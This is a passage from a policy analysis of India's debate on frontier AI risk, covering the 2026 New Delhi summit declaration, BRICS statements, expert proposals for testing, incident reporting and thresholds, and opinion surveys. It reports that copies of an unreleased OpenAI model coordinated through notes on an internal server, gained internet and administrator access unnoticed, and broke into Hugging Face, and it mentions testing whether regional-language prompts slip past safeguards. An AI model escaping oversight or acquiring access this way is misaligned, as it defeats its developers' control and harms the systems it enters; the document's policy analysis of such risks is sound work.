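Modi's opening address suited this agenda. He argued that governance was "not just about managing risks and rivalries" but also about promoting innovation and giving the Global South access to AI, according to the text from India's Prime Minister's Office. The dangers he described were biased training data, cyberattacks, disinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs. He was optimistic about jobs, arguing that technology changes work rather than abolishing it. Near the end he acknowledged that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but replied that only humans hold the key to their shared future. This is a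 reasonable call for responsibility, but it assumes that people will stay in control, which those who worry about loss of control dispute.

### Why New Delhi chose "impact"

The New Delhi summit was the first in the series to be held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Two months earlier, an Indian minister of state had explained the summit's title in a speech at the United Nations (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025, *A Curtain Raiser to the AI Impact Summit*). The minister described the summits as a progression. Bletchley, "a necessary starting point", had dealt with the risks of advanced systems. Seoul had added ethics and inclusion, and Paris had dealt with how to put principles into practice. New Delhi would focus on whether AI was improving healthcare for people with little access to it, or helping farmers cope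 with climate risk.

The minister also argued that developing countries would account for most future users of AI, so their needs should shape the technology. The minister added that governments should now judge their success by the number of lives they improved, rather than by "the number of declarations we sign".

This history leaves out part of what happened in Seoul. The summit added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety, but ministers there also described frontier risk in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley. The sharp break with the earlier summits came in Paris, where India was co-chair.

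The organisers chose three themes for New Delhi: People, Planet and Progress. Like the authors of the Guidelines, they called them sutras. They divided the work into seven areas, or chakras, and the resulting declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), lists voluntary initiatives in each:

- Democratising AI resources: a charter to promote access to basic AI resources and support local innovation.
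- Economic growth and social good: a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another.
- Secure and trusted AI: the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note.
- Science: a network linking research institutions.
- Social empowerment: a platform for exchanging lessons about adoption.
- Human capital: principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development.
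- Resilience, innovation and efficiency: principles for energy-efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure.

The endorsing countries committed to little. They "take note of" or "recognize" these initiatives, and the short text uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

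Support for the declaration was broad, though. Daily Sabah counted 86 countries and two international organisations when the declaration came out, and the ministry's list now has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The endorsers include the United States and Britain, which had not endorsed the Paris statement, as well as China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. The themes Modi emphasised at the summit included protecting children and social values online, according to TV BRICS's *Representatives of 91 countries and international organisations sign AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026).

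### The two declarations side by side

The closest the New Delhi declaration comes to frontier risk is a paragraph on security. It differs from the Bletchley text in several ways:

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What governments need to understand better | "these potential risks" | "the potential security aspects" |
| How pressing this is | "especially urgent" | "remains important" |
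| Worst outcome | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None given |
| Frontier models | A definition and a separate agenda for research and testing | No mention |
| Means of dealing with the problem | Safety testing by developers, risk-based policies and public research | "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks" |

Both texts use the phrase "deepening our understanding", so the New Delhi drafters may have started from the Bletchley sentence and softened it. "Security" is also narrower than "safety". It usually means protecting a system from attackers, which does not cover harm a model causes without being attacked. The word "safety" does not appear in the declaration, although the minister's December speech had listed "safe AI" among the summit's seven areas.

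The drafters had settled the security paragraph at least nine days before the date on the declaration, since it is identical in the revised draft of 10 February, which reached EU delegations in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The draft does not record who proposed the wording. India may have preferred it, or accepted it to win over other governments. The American endorsement makes the second explanation plausible, but it is only a guess.

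### Did New Delhi add development or remove risk?

One view is that India made development a legitimate aim of international cooperation on AI. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) similarly described the summit as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI around the world.

The earlier texts only partly support this view. Governments at Bletchley had already welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity and "address the development gap", and in Seoul they made inclusivity one of three priorities. Development was therefore a legitimate aim from the start, but it came second to safety. In New Delhi it became the main subject, and more than three times as many countries endorsed the declaration as had attended Bletchley. Among them were Bhutan, Ethiopia and Fiji, which had signed none of the three earlier texts. This was a diplomatic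 gain for India, but the declaration does not commit any government to providing computing power, money or models, and it sets no targets for measuring improvements in people's lives.

The opposite view is that governments dropped the language of risk just as the risk was growing. They did drop it, and the Indian government knew about the danger. Three months before the summit, MeitY published the Guidelines, which warned about loss of control. CSIS described MeitY as playing a leading role in organising the summit. Five months after the summit, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

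Most of the risk language had already gone in Paris a year earlier, when France was the host. New Delhi dropped what was left, including the praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The timing looks worse now than it did in February 2026, before the July break-in. Repeating the Bletchley and Seoul texts probably would not have prevented the break-in, since they bound no company. The practical loss was probably in the follow-up. A summit that had kept frontier risk on its agenda could have taken up the unfinished work on thresholds, and India, as host, could have asked the American companies how they tested the models that Indians use.

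The two views are compatible, since New Delhi both gave development more prominence and dropped the warnings. The Bletchley declaration covered catastrophic harm as well as the development gap, so governments did not have to give up one to include the other. The case for development explains what India added in New Delhi, but not why frontier risk was left out.

### BRICS and the United Nations

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his essay, India hosted a BRICS summit that produced another "New Delhi Declaration". BRICS has 11 members, including Brazil, Russia, India and China but not the United States. All 11 adopted the declaration, according to Hindustan Times' *Brics leaders vow crackdown on ‘scam compounds’*.

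Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) quotes the BRICS leaders calling for cooperation on access to AI while ensuring its "safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability", and on "mitigating potential risks". These calls appear in a long sentence that also covers energy efficiency, science and economic growth, and the quoted passage does not specify the risks. The leaders were much more specific about other digital dangers, such as malicious software, cybercrime, disinformation, deepfakes and the compounds where organised gangs run online scams.

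Their main promise on AI was to implement a statement that BRICS leaders had adopted in Brazil in July 2025. According to D'Auria's summary for BRICS Brasil, the leaders asked for fair and equitable access and asserted every country's right to develop AI as well as use it. At a meeting chaired by India in New York that September, BRICS foreign ministers called for AI governance under the United Nations with meaningful participation from developing countries, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025).

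India's position on participation has been consistent since Chandrasekhar asked for a coalition of nations at Bletchley, but it has been slower to accept binding rules made in such a forum. Sandeep Shukla, a cybersecurity expert who directs the research institute IIIT Hyderabad, told Hindustan Times that the BRICS declaration encouraged countries to sign the UN treaty on cybercrime. He said more than 70 countries have signed it, but India has not.

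If Vaishnaw wants an international text to support the globally aligned approach he called for in October, the 2024 Seoul statement is still the most useful one India has signed on keeping control of AI systems.

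## The case for debating frontier AI risk in India now

A think tank in Mumbai called for India's Parliament to debate AI eight months before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Since September 2026, academics, columnists and a few technology executives have argued that India should take frontier risk seriously, though most of them wanted tests, rules or stronger defences rather than a debate. None of those described here asked India to pause its own AI work.

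### Who asked for what

In a report from the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) advised the government to "mandate Parliamentary debate on AI" and so define a long-term national position. They also wanted an open debate outside Parliament that covered economic development, scientific leadership, sovereignty and security, though extreme risk is central to their case. They complained that Indian AI scholars often treat extreme risk as a distraction. In the foreword, Pankaj Saran, an ambassador who convenes the strategic affairs centre NatStrat, asked for a regular conversation that would include scientists, entrepreneurs, MPs, the media and young people. A month later, governments at the New Delhi summit left frontier risk out of their declaration.

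Rajeev Chandrasekhar, an entrepreneur and former junior IT minister, made the clearest call for public debate after the September warnings began. In NDTV's *'Clear And Present Danger'*, an interview that followed Anthropic's report on misuse, he said that the media and the wider public had to take part in the discussion, not just governments, bureaucrats, think tanks and technology experts. "India is not 1.4 billion guinea pigs," he said. "We are citizens." He thought that public discussion had focused too much on breakthroughs and wealth, and too little on democracy and safety.

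Chandrasekhar called Anthropic's report a "fire alarm", but he thought it was wrong to frame the problem as an existential threat. He was most worried about disinformation. AI could act as an "orchestration layer", opening large numbers of social media accounts, writing their posts and making the operation look authentic. He wanted guardrails alongside continued innovation.

Two leaders of Indian AI companies have called for stronger regulation. Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, also wanted India to build its own AI defences against rogue actors and develop AI faster, according to Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks* (2026). Sarvam builds Indian models, so faster development would also suit it. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told Shinde (2026), in *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation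 test*, that frontier AI needed "an independent regulator with actual teeth" that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release. He describes himself as a specialist in AI governance and testing, so he too would probably gain from his proposal.

Vishal Sikka, founder of the AI company Vianai and a former chief executive of Infosys, one of India's largest IT firms, spoke well before any of them. At the February summit, where Infosys's chairman, Nandan Nilekani, warned of a backlash from white-collar workers, Sikka warned about swarms of autonomous agents. Deccan Herald (2026) paraphrased him as saying that they could act recklessly without adequate safeguards and that the world should treat the problem as it had treated nuclear safety. The newspaper named no particular safeguard. About five months later, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sikka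 had identified the danger early, but he was asking for safeguards rather than a public debate or a slowdown.

Three newspaper articles supplied most of the detailed policy:

- Balaraman Ravindran and Jayat Joshi published theirs on 20 September. Ravindran heads the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras and chaired the committee behind the Guidelines.
- Inder Gopal, the Indian Institute of Science professor, wrote in mid-September. He also chairs the Centre of Data for Public Good.
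- Ajay Kumar, a columnist, wrote on 1 October, the day before Gandhi's birthday. In Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) he argued that India could not be a bystander to superintelligence. *Ahimsa* is the principle of non-violence.

The press took up the subject more readily than Parliament, which was in recess for most of the autumn. Hindustan Times ran Bhattacharjee's article as one side of a debate on what could prevent AI from going rogue, and later interviewed the writer Aakash Singh Rathore about his book *Will AI Murder Us All*. The closest the government has come to a debate is promising a public consultation on its AI paper. The plans that officials described in November include incident reports and tests before release, although nobody has shown that the articles influenced those plans.

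### The argument

None of these authors sets out the whole case, but together they make an argument with four steps:

1. Frontier models can do serious harm in India even though India builds none.
2. People outside India decide how to develop, test and release them.
3. A country without a considered view of the risks cannot bargain over those decisions.
4. Rules take years to write, while capabilities change within months, so the work has to start now.

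Waslekar and colleagues feared that terrorists who now have to smuggle people and weapons into India could instead use AI to help them design a pathogen. Dense cities, weak rural health services and porous borders would help it spread. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, had said that choosing between worrying about a rogue AI and worrying about a virus would be "no contest". Gopal replied that this was a false choice, because AI can make a biological attack more likely and more damaging. These are plausible routes to harm in India rather than estimates of how likely it is.

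Hardly anyone disputes that people outside India make the decisions about frontier AI, which is why Gopal called India a passive spectator. Kumar added that neither the United States nor China is likely to slow down alone, since the other might pull ahead. He therefore saw danger both in superintelligence itself and in its concentration in two countries.

Rathore described the same race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side makes the choice that looks rational and both end up worse off. In Hindustan Times' *Aakash Singh Rathore*, he called the inevitability of AI "a trap", because it comes from this contest rather than from the technology. That is a useful correction to fatalism, but recognising the dilemma does not release anyone from it. The players need an agreement they can check, and a country outside the race might help them reach one.

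The third step matters most because it is the only one that gives a reason to debate the danger. India could be exposed to a risk and have no say in it, and a debate might still change nothing. Saran argued that India has bargaining power because it supplies AI companies with customers, talent and data, and can legitimately demand responsible behaviour in return. Waslekar and colleagues pointed out that China, South Korea, Brazil, the UAE and South Africa had already proposed ways to govern extreme risks, so India could have little say when countries settled the rules.

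India's record at the AI summits supports the case for a debate now. It backed work on thresholds for severe risk at the Seoul summit, then co-chaired the Paris summit, which dropped them. A government with a settled position would have had reason to defend the thresholds or explain why it no longer wanted them.

But a government can form a considered view in private. Diplomats often negotiate over trade and nuclear material without a national debate, and a noisy one could make them less flexible. The better reason for a public debate is accountability. Vaishnaw never said which risks had crossed his threshold. MPs could have asked him, and his answer would have given India's negotiators a position to work from. This is a good argument for hearings and questions in Parliament, but a weaker one for a national debate about the odds of extinction, which would not help negotiators decide what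 to ask for.

The OpenAI incidents, as described in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026), best illustrate the argument about speed. In the first phase, during a training run, copies of an unreleased model found that they could leave notes for one another on an internal server. They had internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six weeks. OpenAI noticed them only when they crashed the server. The company needed about two months, as well as Hugging Face's own disclosure, to fully understand what had happened. By comparison, India's voluntary Guidelines took about two years to prepare.

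Rapid AI progress also makes it harder to write good rules. A threshold that Parliament fixed in 2027 could be obsolete before anyone enforced it. Sikka's comparison fits poorly here, since countries worked out nuclear safety over decades. If AI develops too fast for that, India would need both an early start and a law that regulators can update quickly.

### What they propose

Ravindran and Joshi found India's guidelines thoughtful but wanted experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect" AI systems. Gopal would fund the AI Safety Institute, or a similar body, to evaluate models rather than only advise on them. Its staff would test for dangerous capabilities, measure how far agents can act on their own, and look for weaknesses that matter particularly in India. For example, they would test whether a prompt in a regional language can get past safeguards that stop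 the same request in English. Another test would cover attacks on systems close to UPI, India's instant-payment network.

Some tools for simpler tests already exist. In a Tamil-language interview published on 28 October, Ravindran said that his team had built 120 tools that measure the accuracy and quality of AI in seven languages (ETV Bharat, 2026). He also asked the central government to set up a body to check how reliable AI's answers are. Frontier testing would still need different methods and probably different staff, because a tool that catches a chatbot's factual errors will not show whether an agent can break into a bank's computer systems.

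Testers in India could do much of this work on the products that companies sell there. They would not have caught the July break-in, because it began inside OpenAI. Catching it would have taken independent evaluators inside the company, of the kind Amodei proposed. Gopal objected that companies control such access, and can change the terms to avoid detection, unless governments make it compulsory. Anthropic has since agreed on embedded evaluation with Accenture's AI business, according to *AI ambition needs guardrails* in the Financial Express. This brings in outsiders, but through an agreement between two companies. Padmanabhuni's regulator could go further and block a release in India until it had seen the evidence it wanted.

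Ravindran and Joshi also wanted rules on tiered access. Ordinary users would typically get a model with its riskier functions blocked, and people with a good reason, such as hospital researchers or a bank's security team, could apply for fuller access. Applicants would be hard to check. Gopal pointed out in his discussion of biological rules that biologists looking for a cure may need much the same information as someone making a weapon.

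Kumar's tiers would apply to the models. He wanted legal thresholds of capability, with stricter testing and oversight above each one, much as laboratories take more precautions with more dangerous pathogens. The more a system could do by itself, the more evidence its developer would have to produce before deploying it. He thought regulators should keep checking after deployment, because a system's abilities can change while its job stays the same. A customer-service AI might become able to spot errors in how a company is run and correct them without asking. Regulators who had classified it only by its original use would still be treating it as a harmless chatbot.

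Kumar would have Parliament pass one law delegating authority to regulators, who could then respond to new dangers without returning for another vote. His examples were emergency approval for drugs and aviation rules that let authorities act when they discover a new safety risk. Delegated authority is the most practical way to regulate quickly enough, but it depends heavily on the officials who use it. The abandoned advisory of March 2024 showed how much a vague demand for permission can alarm start-ups. A regulator with the powers Kumar proposes would need published thresholds and a way for companies to appeal.

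Ravindran and Joshi's third request was mandatory incident reporting, under which a company would have to tell the authorities about a serious failure within a set time so that operators of similar systems could protect themselves. Ravindran separately said in DT Next's *Building bigger AI models sans safety systems worrying* that larger companies had a responsibility to disclose significant incidents and be honest about the limits of their systems. Ministry sources said that existing rules already covered AI-related cybersecurity incidents and that the ministry was tightening the norms on how soon companies must report and what they must include, according to Kumari.

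Reporting requires few resources, and it would help with ordinary fraud and data theft as well. But companies can report only what they notice, and OpenAI missed signals for weeks. A duty limited to incidents in India might also miss a failure at an American laboratory that had no Indian victims, even if Indians used a closely related model. The rule would therefore have to cover foreign developers whose models are sold in India, wherever the incident happened.

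Waslekar and colleagues approached the subject through national security. They wanted the National Security Council to set up a unit to watch for extreme AI threats and rehearse scenarios such as an AI-enabled biological attack. India could run these exercises without permission from an American company, and they would clarify each ministry's responsibilities. Their other main proposal, to require a national security impact report for every model developed in India or imported, is far too broad. Applied literally, it would cover a small speech model for farmers as well as the latest ChatGPT. Kumar's thresholds would be a sensible way to narrow it.

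The last group of proposals concerns international rules. Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) reported on experts who wanted India-specific rules for deepfakes, cyberattacks and other AI risks. Gopal, Kumar and Bhattacharjee wanted India to help write international rules. Gopal proposed two agreements. One would restrict the use of AI for biological and other weapons, and being a major vaccine maker would give India standing in the talks. Under the other, countries would test frontier models for acute risks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (whether a model does what people intend) and certify them before release. He thought India could help design this system as a credible neutral party and a heavy user of both American and Chinese models.

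Gopal also wanted to protect open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because they help poorer countries catch up. The two aims can conflict because a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that people have already copied. A certifier would therefore have reason to be stricter with open-weight models, and India would have to decide how much strictness to accept.

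Kumar favoured a coalition in which countries outside the US-China rivalry would share information and develop ways to verify what companies and states are doing. Bhattacharjee wanted binding standards, outside evaluation and disclosure of serious failures. He also asked who would switch off a system that had begun to improve itself and slipped out of control, and said no international forum would answer that question.

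### The strongest objection

Even if Parliament held the debate and concluded that the danger was grave, it is not obvious what India would do differently. Ravi Venkatesan, who founded the Institute for Human Flourishing, told CNA that domestic restraint would not stop global firms from deploying AI to Indian customers and would only slow down Indian firms and workers. The winter session is also short, so debating superintelligence would leave less time to discuss fraud and graduates who cannot find work.

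Waslekar and colleagues accepted that the worry about distraction was valid, but said it ignored long-term and critical risks, especially to national security. This is true, but it doesn't show that India can do anything about those risks. A better reply is that Venkatesan was objecting to slower adoption, which none of these writers proposed. They asked for tests, incident reports and a place in negotiations. The tests and incident reports would help against fraud and cyberattacks even if nobody ever loses control of a frontier model. A few days of parliamentary hearings on those measures would not take much attention away from present harms.

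The objection still has force against a debate about extinction. Even Ravindran, who proposed some of the firmest measures, dislikes that debate. Four days after his article appeared, he told Warrier (2026), in *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'*, that there was no "clean path from AI development to human extermination". In the second part of the interview, *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity* (Warrier, 2026), he accused the West of scaring others away from AI to protect its lead. Yet he also questioned the economic value of building superintelligence and wished that investors would agree not to fund it, much as the world has held back from human cloning. His distrust of the forecasts and the motives behind them is consistent with wanting inspectors.

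Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, disagreed with the alarm more completely. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reported his speech at a conference in New Delhi on 22 October. He said the Hugging Face break-in had exposed "engineering problems to be solved", and compared AI with aircraft, which engineers had made safer by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. The comparison is fair, but it helps the other side, perhaps more than he intended. Aviation became safe partly because the law made airlines report accidents, independent investigators published the causes and regulators could ground an aircraft. Kumar had used aviation three weeks earlier to argue for that kind of authority.

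## The case for putting adoption and present harms first

Many Indian officials and business leaders accept that advanced AI could be dangerous but think India has more urgent work to do. S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, gave the official version of this view in September 2026, after the warnings from the American companies. At a semiconductor event he said that the "existential threat that AI poses is something that people recognise", and that the frontier laboratories were working on it. He added that AI also has many uses "that will enhance productivity", and Business Today reported that he mentioned manufacturing, healthcare and governance. Leaving the danger to the laboratories is convenient for India, but it means relying on companies whose safeguards had failed two months earlier.

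Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, a think tank, told CNA that the countries and companies building the most powerful models had largely shaped the debate about slowing AI development. For India and much of the Global South, she thought, the more relevant question was how to use AI in farming, schools and public services. Ravi Venkatesan argued that for most Indian workers "the risk is too little diffusion, not too much". In the Financial Express, the chairperson of the GTT Foundation argued that economic growth was a more immediate priority for India than existential risk, but added that safety mattered as much in India as anywhere else.

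Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys, thinks adoption is also how AI can keep public support. Speaking alongside Amodei at the New Delhi summit in February, he said that blue-collar resentment had led to the "train wreck of globalisation" and that white-collar resentment would do the same to AI. The public mostly sees deepfakes and higher power bills, so he wanted the industry to spread useful applications quickly. Drawing on India's experience with UPI and with Aadhaar, the digital identity system whose creation he led, he said that spreading a technology to a billion people takes institutions, trust and negotiation with incumbents. He also said people should be able to speak to a computer in their own dialect. Deccan Herald quoted him as wanting India to become the "use case capital of the world".

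He repeated the warning in March at the Raisina Dialogue, a foreign policy conference in Delhi, saying AI could face a backlash if it failed to improve everyday life (Business Today, 2026). But white-collar resentment would come largely from adoption itself. Getting a farmer better prices through an AI service would not console a graduate whom Infosys no longer needs to hire. Faster adoption would prevent a backlash only if some of the benefits reached the people who lost work.

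There are three separate arguments for this view: the Indian state has little attention to spare; delaying adoption leaves people with worse health, less schooling and lower incomes; and AI is already hurting people.

### Limited attention and state capacity

V. Anantha Nageswaran, the government's chief economic adviser, told the February summit that AI was "a stress test of our state capacity". The Indian Express' *For India, AI a ‘stress test’ of state capacity* (2026) reports that he cited an official estimate that India must create at least 8 million jobs a year. Few Indian workers have formal training. He wanted better basic schooling, large-scale training and fewer restrictions on labour-intensive services, and he warned of social and economic instability if the government did not act decisively.

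The government has had trouble spending the money it set aside for AI. It budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the IndiaAI Mission in 2025–26, cut this to ₹800 crore during the year and allocated ₹1,000 crore for the next, according to Deccan Herald's *AI Moment*. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published in October 2026, found that India was building AI computing capacity faster than it could use it, even at subsidised rates. The shortage of people and organisations that can put AI to work therefore seems greater than the shortage of chips.

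*India's AI moment*, a February editorial in Business Standard, described a choice between chasing frontier-scale models and spending scarce resources on systems for particular industries. Training one frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so scarce resources are a strong argument against India building one, but a much weaker argument against testing foreign models, which would cost a small fraction of that.

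The government also neglects some of the present harms. Singh told CNA that India's main labour-force survey is not designed to show how AI is changing particular occupations. Achyuta Ghosh of HFS Research said that government and industry had put far more effort into announcing infrastructure and training than into measuring what was happening to jobs. Both problems support the claim that capacity is scarce. But the government had spent very little time on frontier risk before September, so that work can hardly explain why it failed to count lost jobs.

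### The cost of slow adoption

Krishnan made the humanitarian case at the February summit, saying that governments would never have enough teachers, doctors or judges but that AI could make the existing ones more productive. The economist Michael Kremer told the same session of early evidence that one hour a week of adaptive learning, which adjusts lessons to each pupil, had doubled the pace of learning. If that held across India's schools, children would lose a great deal of learning with every year of delay. But The Hans India's *AI must succeed beyond hype to deliver solutions that improve lives* (2026) gave no sample size or comparison group for the result. Iqbal Singh Dhaliwal, who runs the poverty research network J-PAL, reminded the audience that development has seen many "silver bullets come and go" and asked for rigorous evaluation.

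The evidence from farming and health is less precise. Deccan Herald reports that AI platforms have improved price discovery and logistics for nearly 1.8 million farmers in 12 states, and that cheap screening tools are helping to detect cancer early in places with few resources. The farming figure shows how many people a service reached but not how much more they earned, and there is no comparable figure for how many patients benefited from earlier diagnosis.

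The income India could lose by falling behind on AI is easier to see in the technology industry. India's IT and business-process firms earned about $315 billion in the 2026 financial year, and multinational companies employ about 2.36 million people at 2,117 in-house centres in the country. Clients now expect faster work at lower cost. If Indian providers fell behind, Ghosh told CNA, the work could go to foreign competitors, back to the clients or to software platforms. Venkatesan was more concerned about small and informal businesses. He wanted AI to help them find customers and qualify for loans, and suggested reaching them through farmer organisations, self-help groups and local accountants as well as apps.

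Few of the measures proposed for frontier risk would delay AI adoption in India. Incident reporting, for example, would not hold up a tutoring program or a crop-price service, and many such services need only modest models. Slower frontier development in California would also delay better models for Indian users, but few Indian firms pay even for existing tools. Vetting before release is the measure most likely to cause a real delay, since Indian firms might get a new model months after their competitors abroad.

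### Harms that are already here

Deepfakes have the firmest place on the government's agenda, as a key focus of the planned consultation. Fraud is a more familiar problem. Krishnan said in July that AI lets criminals mount more sophisticated attacks but helps defenders respond faster, according to The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026). It is hard to say how much fraud depends on AI, since a scam call can succeed with or without a cloned voice.

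There are more numbers on jobs, but they are hard to interpret. Tata Consultancy Services, one of India's largest IT firms, announced in 2025 that it would lay off more than 12,000 people in a restructuring. In *India's AI problem isn't ambition, it's absorption*, Sachdeva (2026) put the IT industry's revenue growth at 6.1% and its headcount growth at 2.3%. The gap could mean that AI is replacing some labour, or that firms are earning more per worker by moving into better-paid work. In February the main index of Indian IT shares fell by more than 15% in about a week and a half, after Anthropic launched a tool that can review contracts. Investors' fears are not job losses, but they suggest that this present harm is closely connected to the frontier companies.

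Much of the damage may never appear in layoff figures. Ghosh said firms were shrinking their teams by replacing fewer people who left and creating fewer new positions. The simple work that graduates used to start on also trained them, which made the industry, in his words, "in effect, a national skilling system". Jaspreet Bindra, who co-founded the AI training firm AI&Beyond, worried that companies would keep demanding experienced workers without preserving the junior jobs where people gain experience.

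Krishnan expects a net gain in jobs. He told The Federal's *AI Impact Summit* that NITI Aayog estimates India might lose about 2 million jobs to AI and gain 4 million. The new jobs may not go to the coders who lose theirs. The estimate is also a forecast, so anyone who relies on it is in a weak position to dismiss frontier risk for resting on forecasts.

Chiranjib Sen, an academic at BML Munjal University, argued in The India Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and India's Industrial Strategy* (2026) that it was unwise to "sleepwalk into AI adoption". He wrote that new jobs can take decades to appear and that India should not introduce AI faster than it can control the displacement of workers. Sen called unemployment the most immediate threat but superintelligent AI the biggest, so he does not belong fully to either side of the debate.

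Putting adoption first and putting present harms first can lead to opposite policies. Venkatesan does not want adoption to slow, whereas Sen wants the state to moderate its speed. Bindra's compromise is the most practical. He would let general use of AI spread freely and slow adoption only where mistakes, opaque decisions or concentrated power could permanently harm people, such as in hiring, credit, welfare, healthcare and workplace surveillance.

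### What Indians tell pollsters

Two recent surveys give very different pictures of Indian opinion, largely because they asked different people. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed a nationally representative sample face to face between January and April 2025. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reported the results for 25 countries. The polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed about 1,000 Indians online between 20 March and 3 April 2026.

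| | Poushter and colleagues | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents in India | National sample of adults | Mostly urban and better-off adults |
| Knowledge of AI | 14% had heard or read a lot about it | 82% said they understood what it was |
| Feelings about AI | 19% more concerned than excited, 16% more excited, 39% equally both | 63% nervous, 79% excited |
| Regulation | 89% trusted India to regulate AI effectively | 83% wanted companies to have to disclose their use of AI |

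Another 32% of Pew's Indian respondents had heard a little about AI, bringing the total who had heard of it to 46%, the lowest of the 25 countries, according to BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds*. About a quarter gave no answer when Pew asked how AI made them feel. Awareness has probably grown since early 2025, but that cannot explain most of the gap. Ipsos's India report describes its respondents as affluent online consumers. When officials or companies say Indians are excited about AI, they are mostly describing this group.

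The 89% who trusted India to regulate AI were the largest share in any country Pew surveyed, and about twice the American figure of 44%. Since fewer than half of the Indian respondents had heard of AI, many were probably expressing confidence in the government rather than judging its AI policy. Trust was lower in an earlier online survey, where 65% trusted the government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos, 2025).

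In Ipsos's 2026 survey, 65% of Indian respondents thought AI would improve the national economy, but 58% thought it could replace their job. The second figure makes Nilekani's warning about white-collar workers look reasonable. Indians are still far less worried about AI than Americans, 52% of whom told Pew Research Center (2026) in June that they were more concerned than excited.

None of these questions was about catastrophic risk, and both Indian surveys finished before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The surveys show substantial support for transparency and government regulation, but neither side can use them to claim that the public shares its view of frontier models.

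### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out present harms

The case for leaving frontier risk alone would be strong if time spent on extinction risk always took time away from helping fraud victims. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. They published their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five news items about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

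The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. The second experiment gave some support to the fear of distraction, because people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

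This is good evidence about what people worry about straight after reading the news. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a ministry with a handful of qualified staff cannot assign them all to two problems at once, whereas a person can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concluded that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

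*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at institutions and found little evidence that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms. One example was California, where the governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 even though existential risk was also a prominent topic. Such cases show that a legislature can deal with both, but not what it would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

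India's experience so far is consistent with this. A month after the September warnings, the planned consultation still focused on deepfakes, and the warnings may have helped the people who wanted a law against deepfakes. The clearest case of one subject displacing another was at the New Delhi summit, where governments promoted development and dropped frontier risk. Deepfakes and frontier models could still compete for attention later, when the same few officials have to draft rules on both.

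### Whether safety helps adoption

People who want stronger safeguards often reply that nobody will adopt a technology they cannot trust. Krishnan himself made a similar point in July, when he described cybersecurity as one of the most important concerns if India was to preserve the benefits of digitisation, according to The Pioneer.

The Ipsos results weaken the simplest version of this argument. Among Indian respondents, 67% used AI tools even when they did not fully trust them, and 63% did not always check the output. A lack of trust evidently does not stop these people from using AI, so better safeguards might not make them use it more. But they still need safeguards, because a wrong answer can do more damage when nobody checks it.

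Businesses have other reasons to care about safety. A hospital or bank that deploys a faulty system may have to compensate the people it harms. The GTT Foundation's chairperson suggested in the Financial Express that Indian software companies could sell cybersecurity and safety testing to AI developers and their customers.

A defender of the adoption-first view can accept all this and reply that most of it concerns ordinary product safety. India can make diagnoses more accurate and payments more secure without discussing superintelligence. But product safety is harder to separate from frontier risk once a bank builds an agent on a foreign frontier model, because if that model tends to exceed its instructions, this may affect the bank's customers. One serious accident could set adoption back further than a few weeks of testing would. Someone who cares only about adoption therefore has good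 reason to want frontier models tested before they get access to payment systems or patient records.

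## The case that the warnings serve leading companies and India should build its own AI

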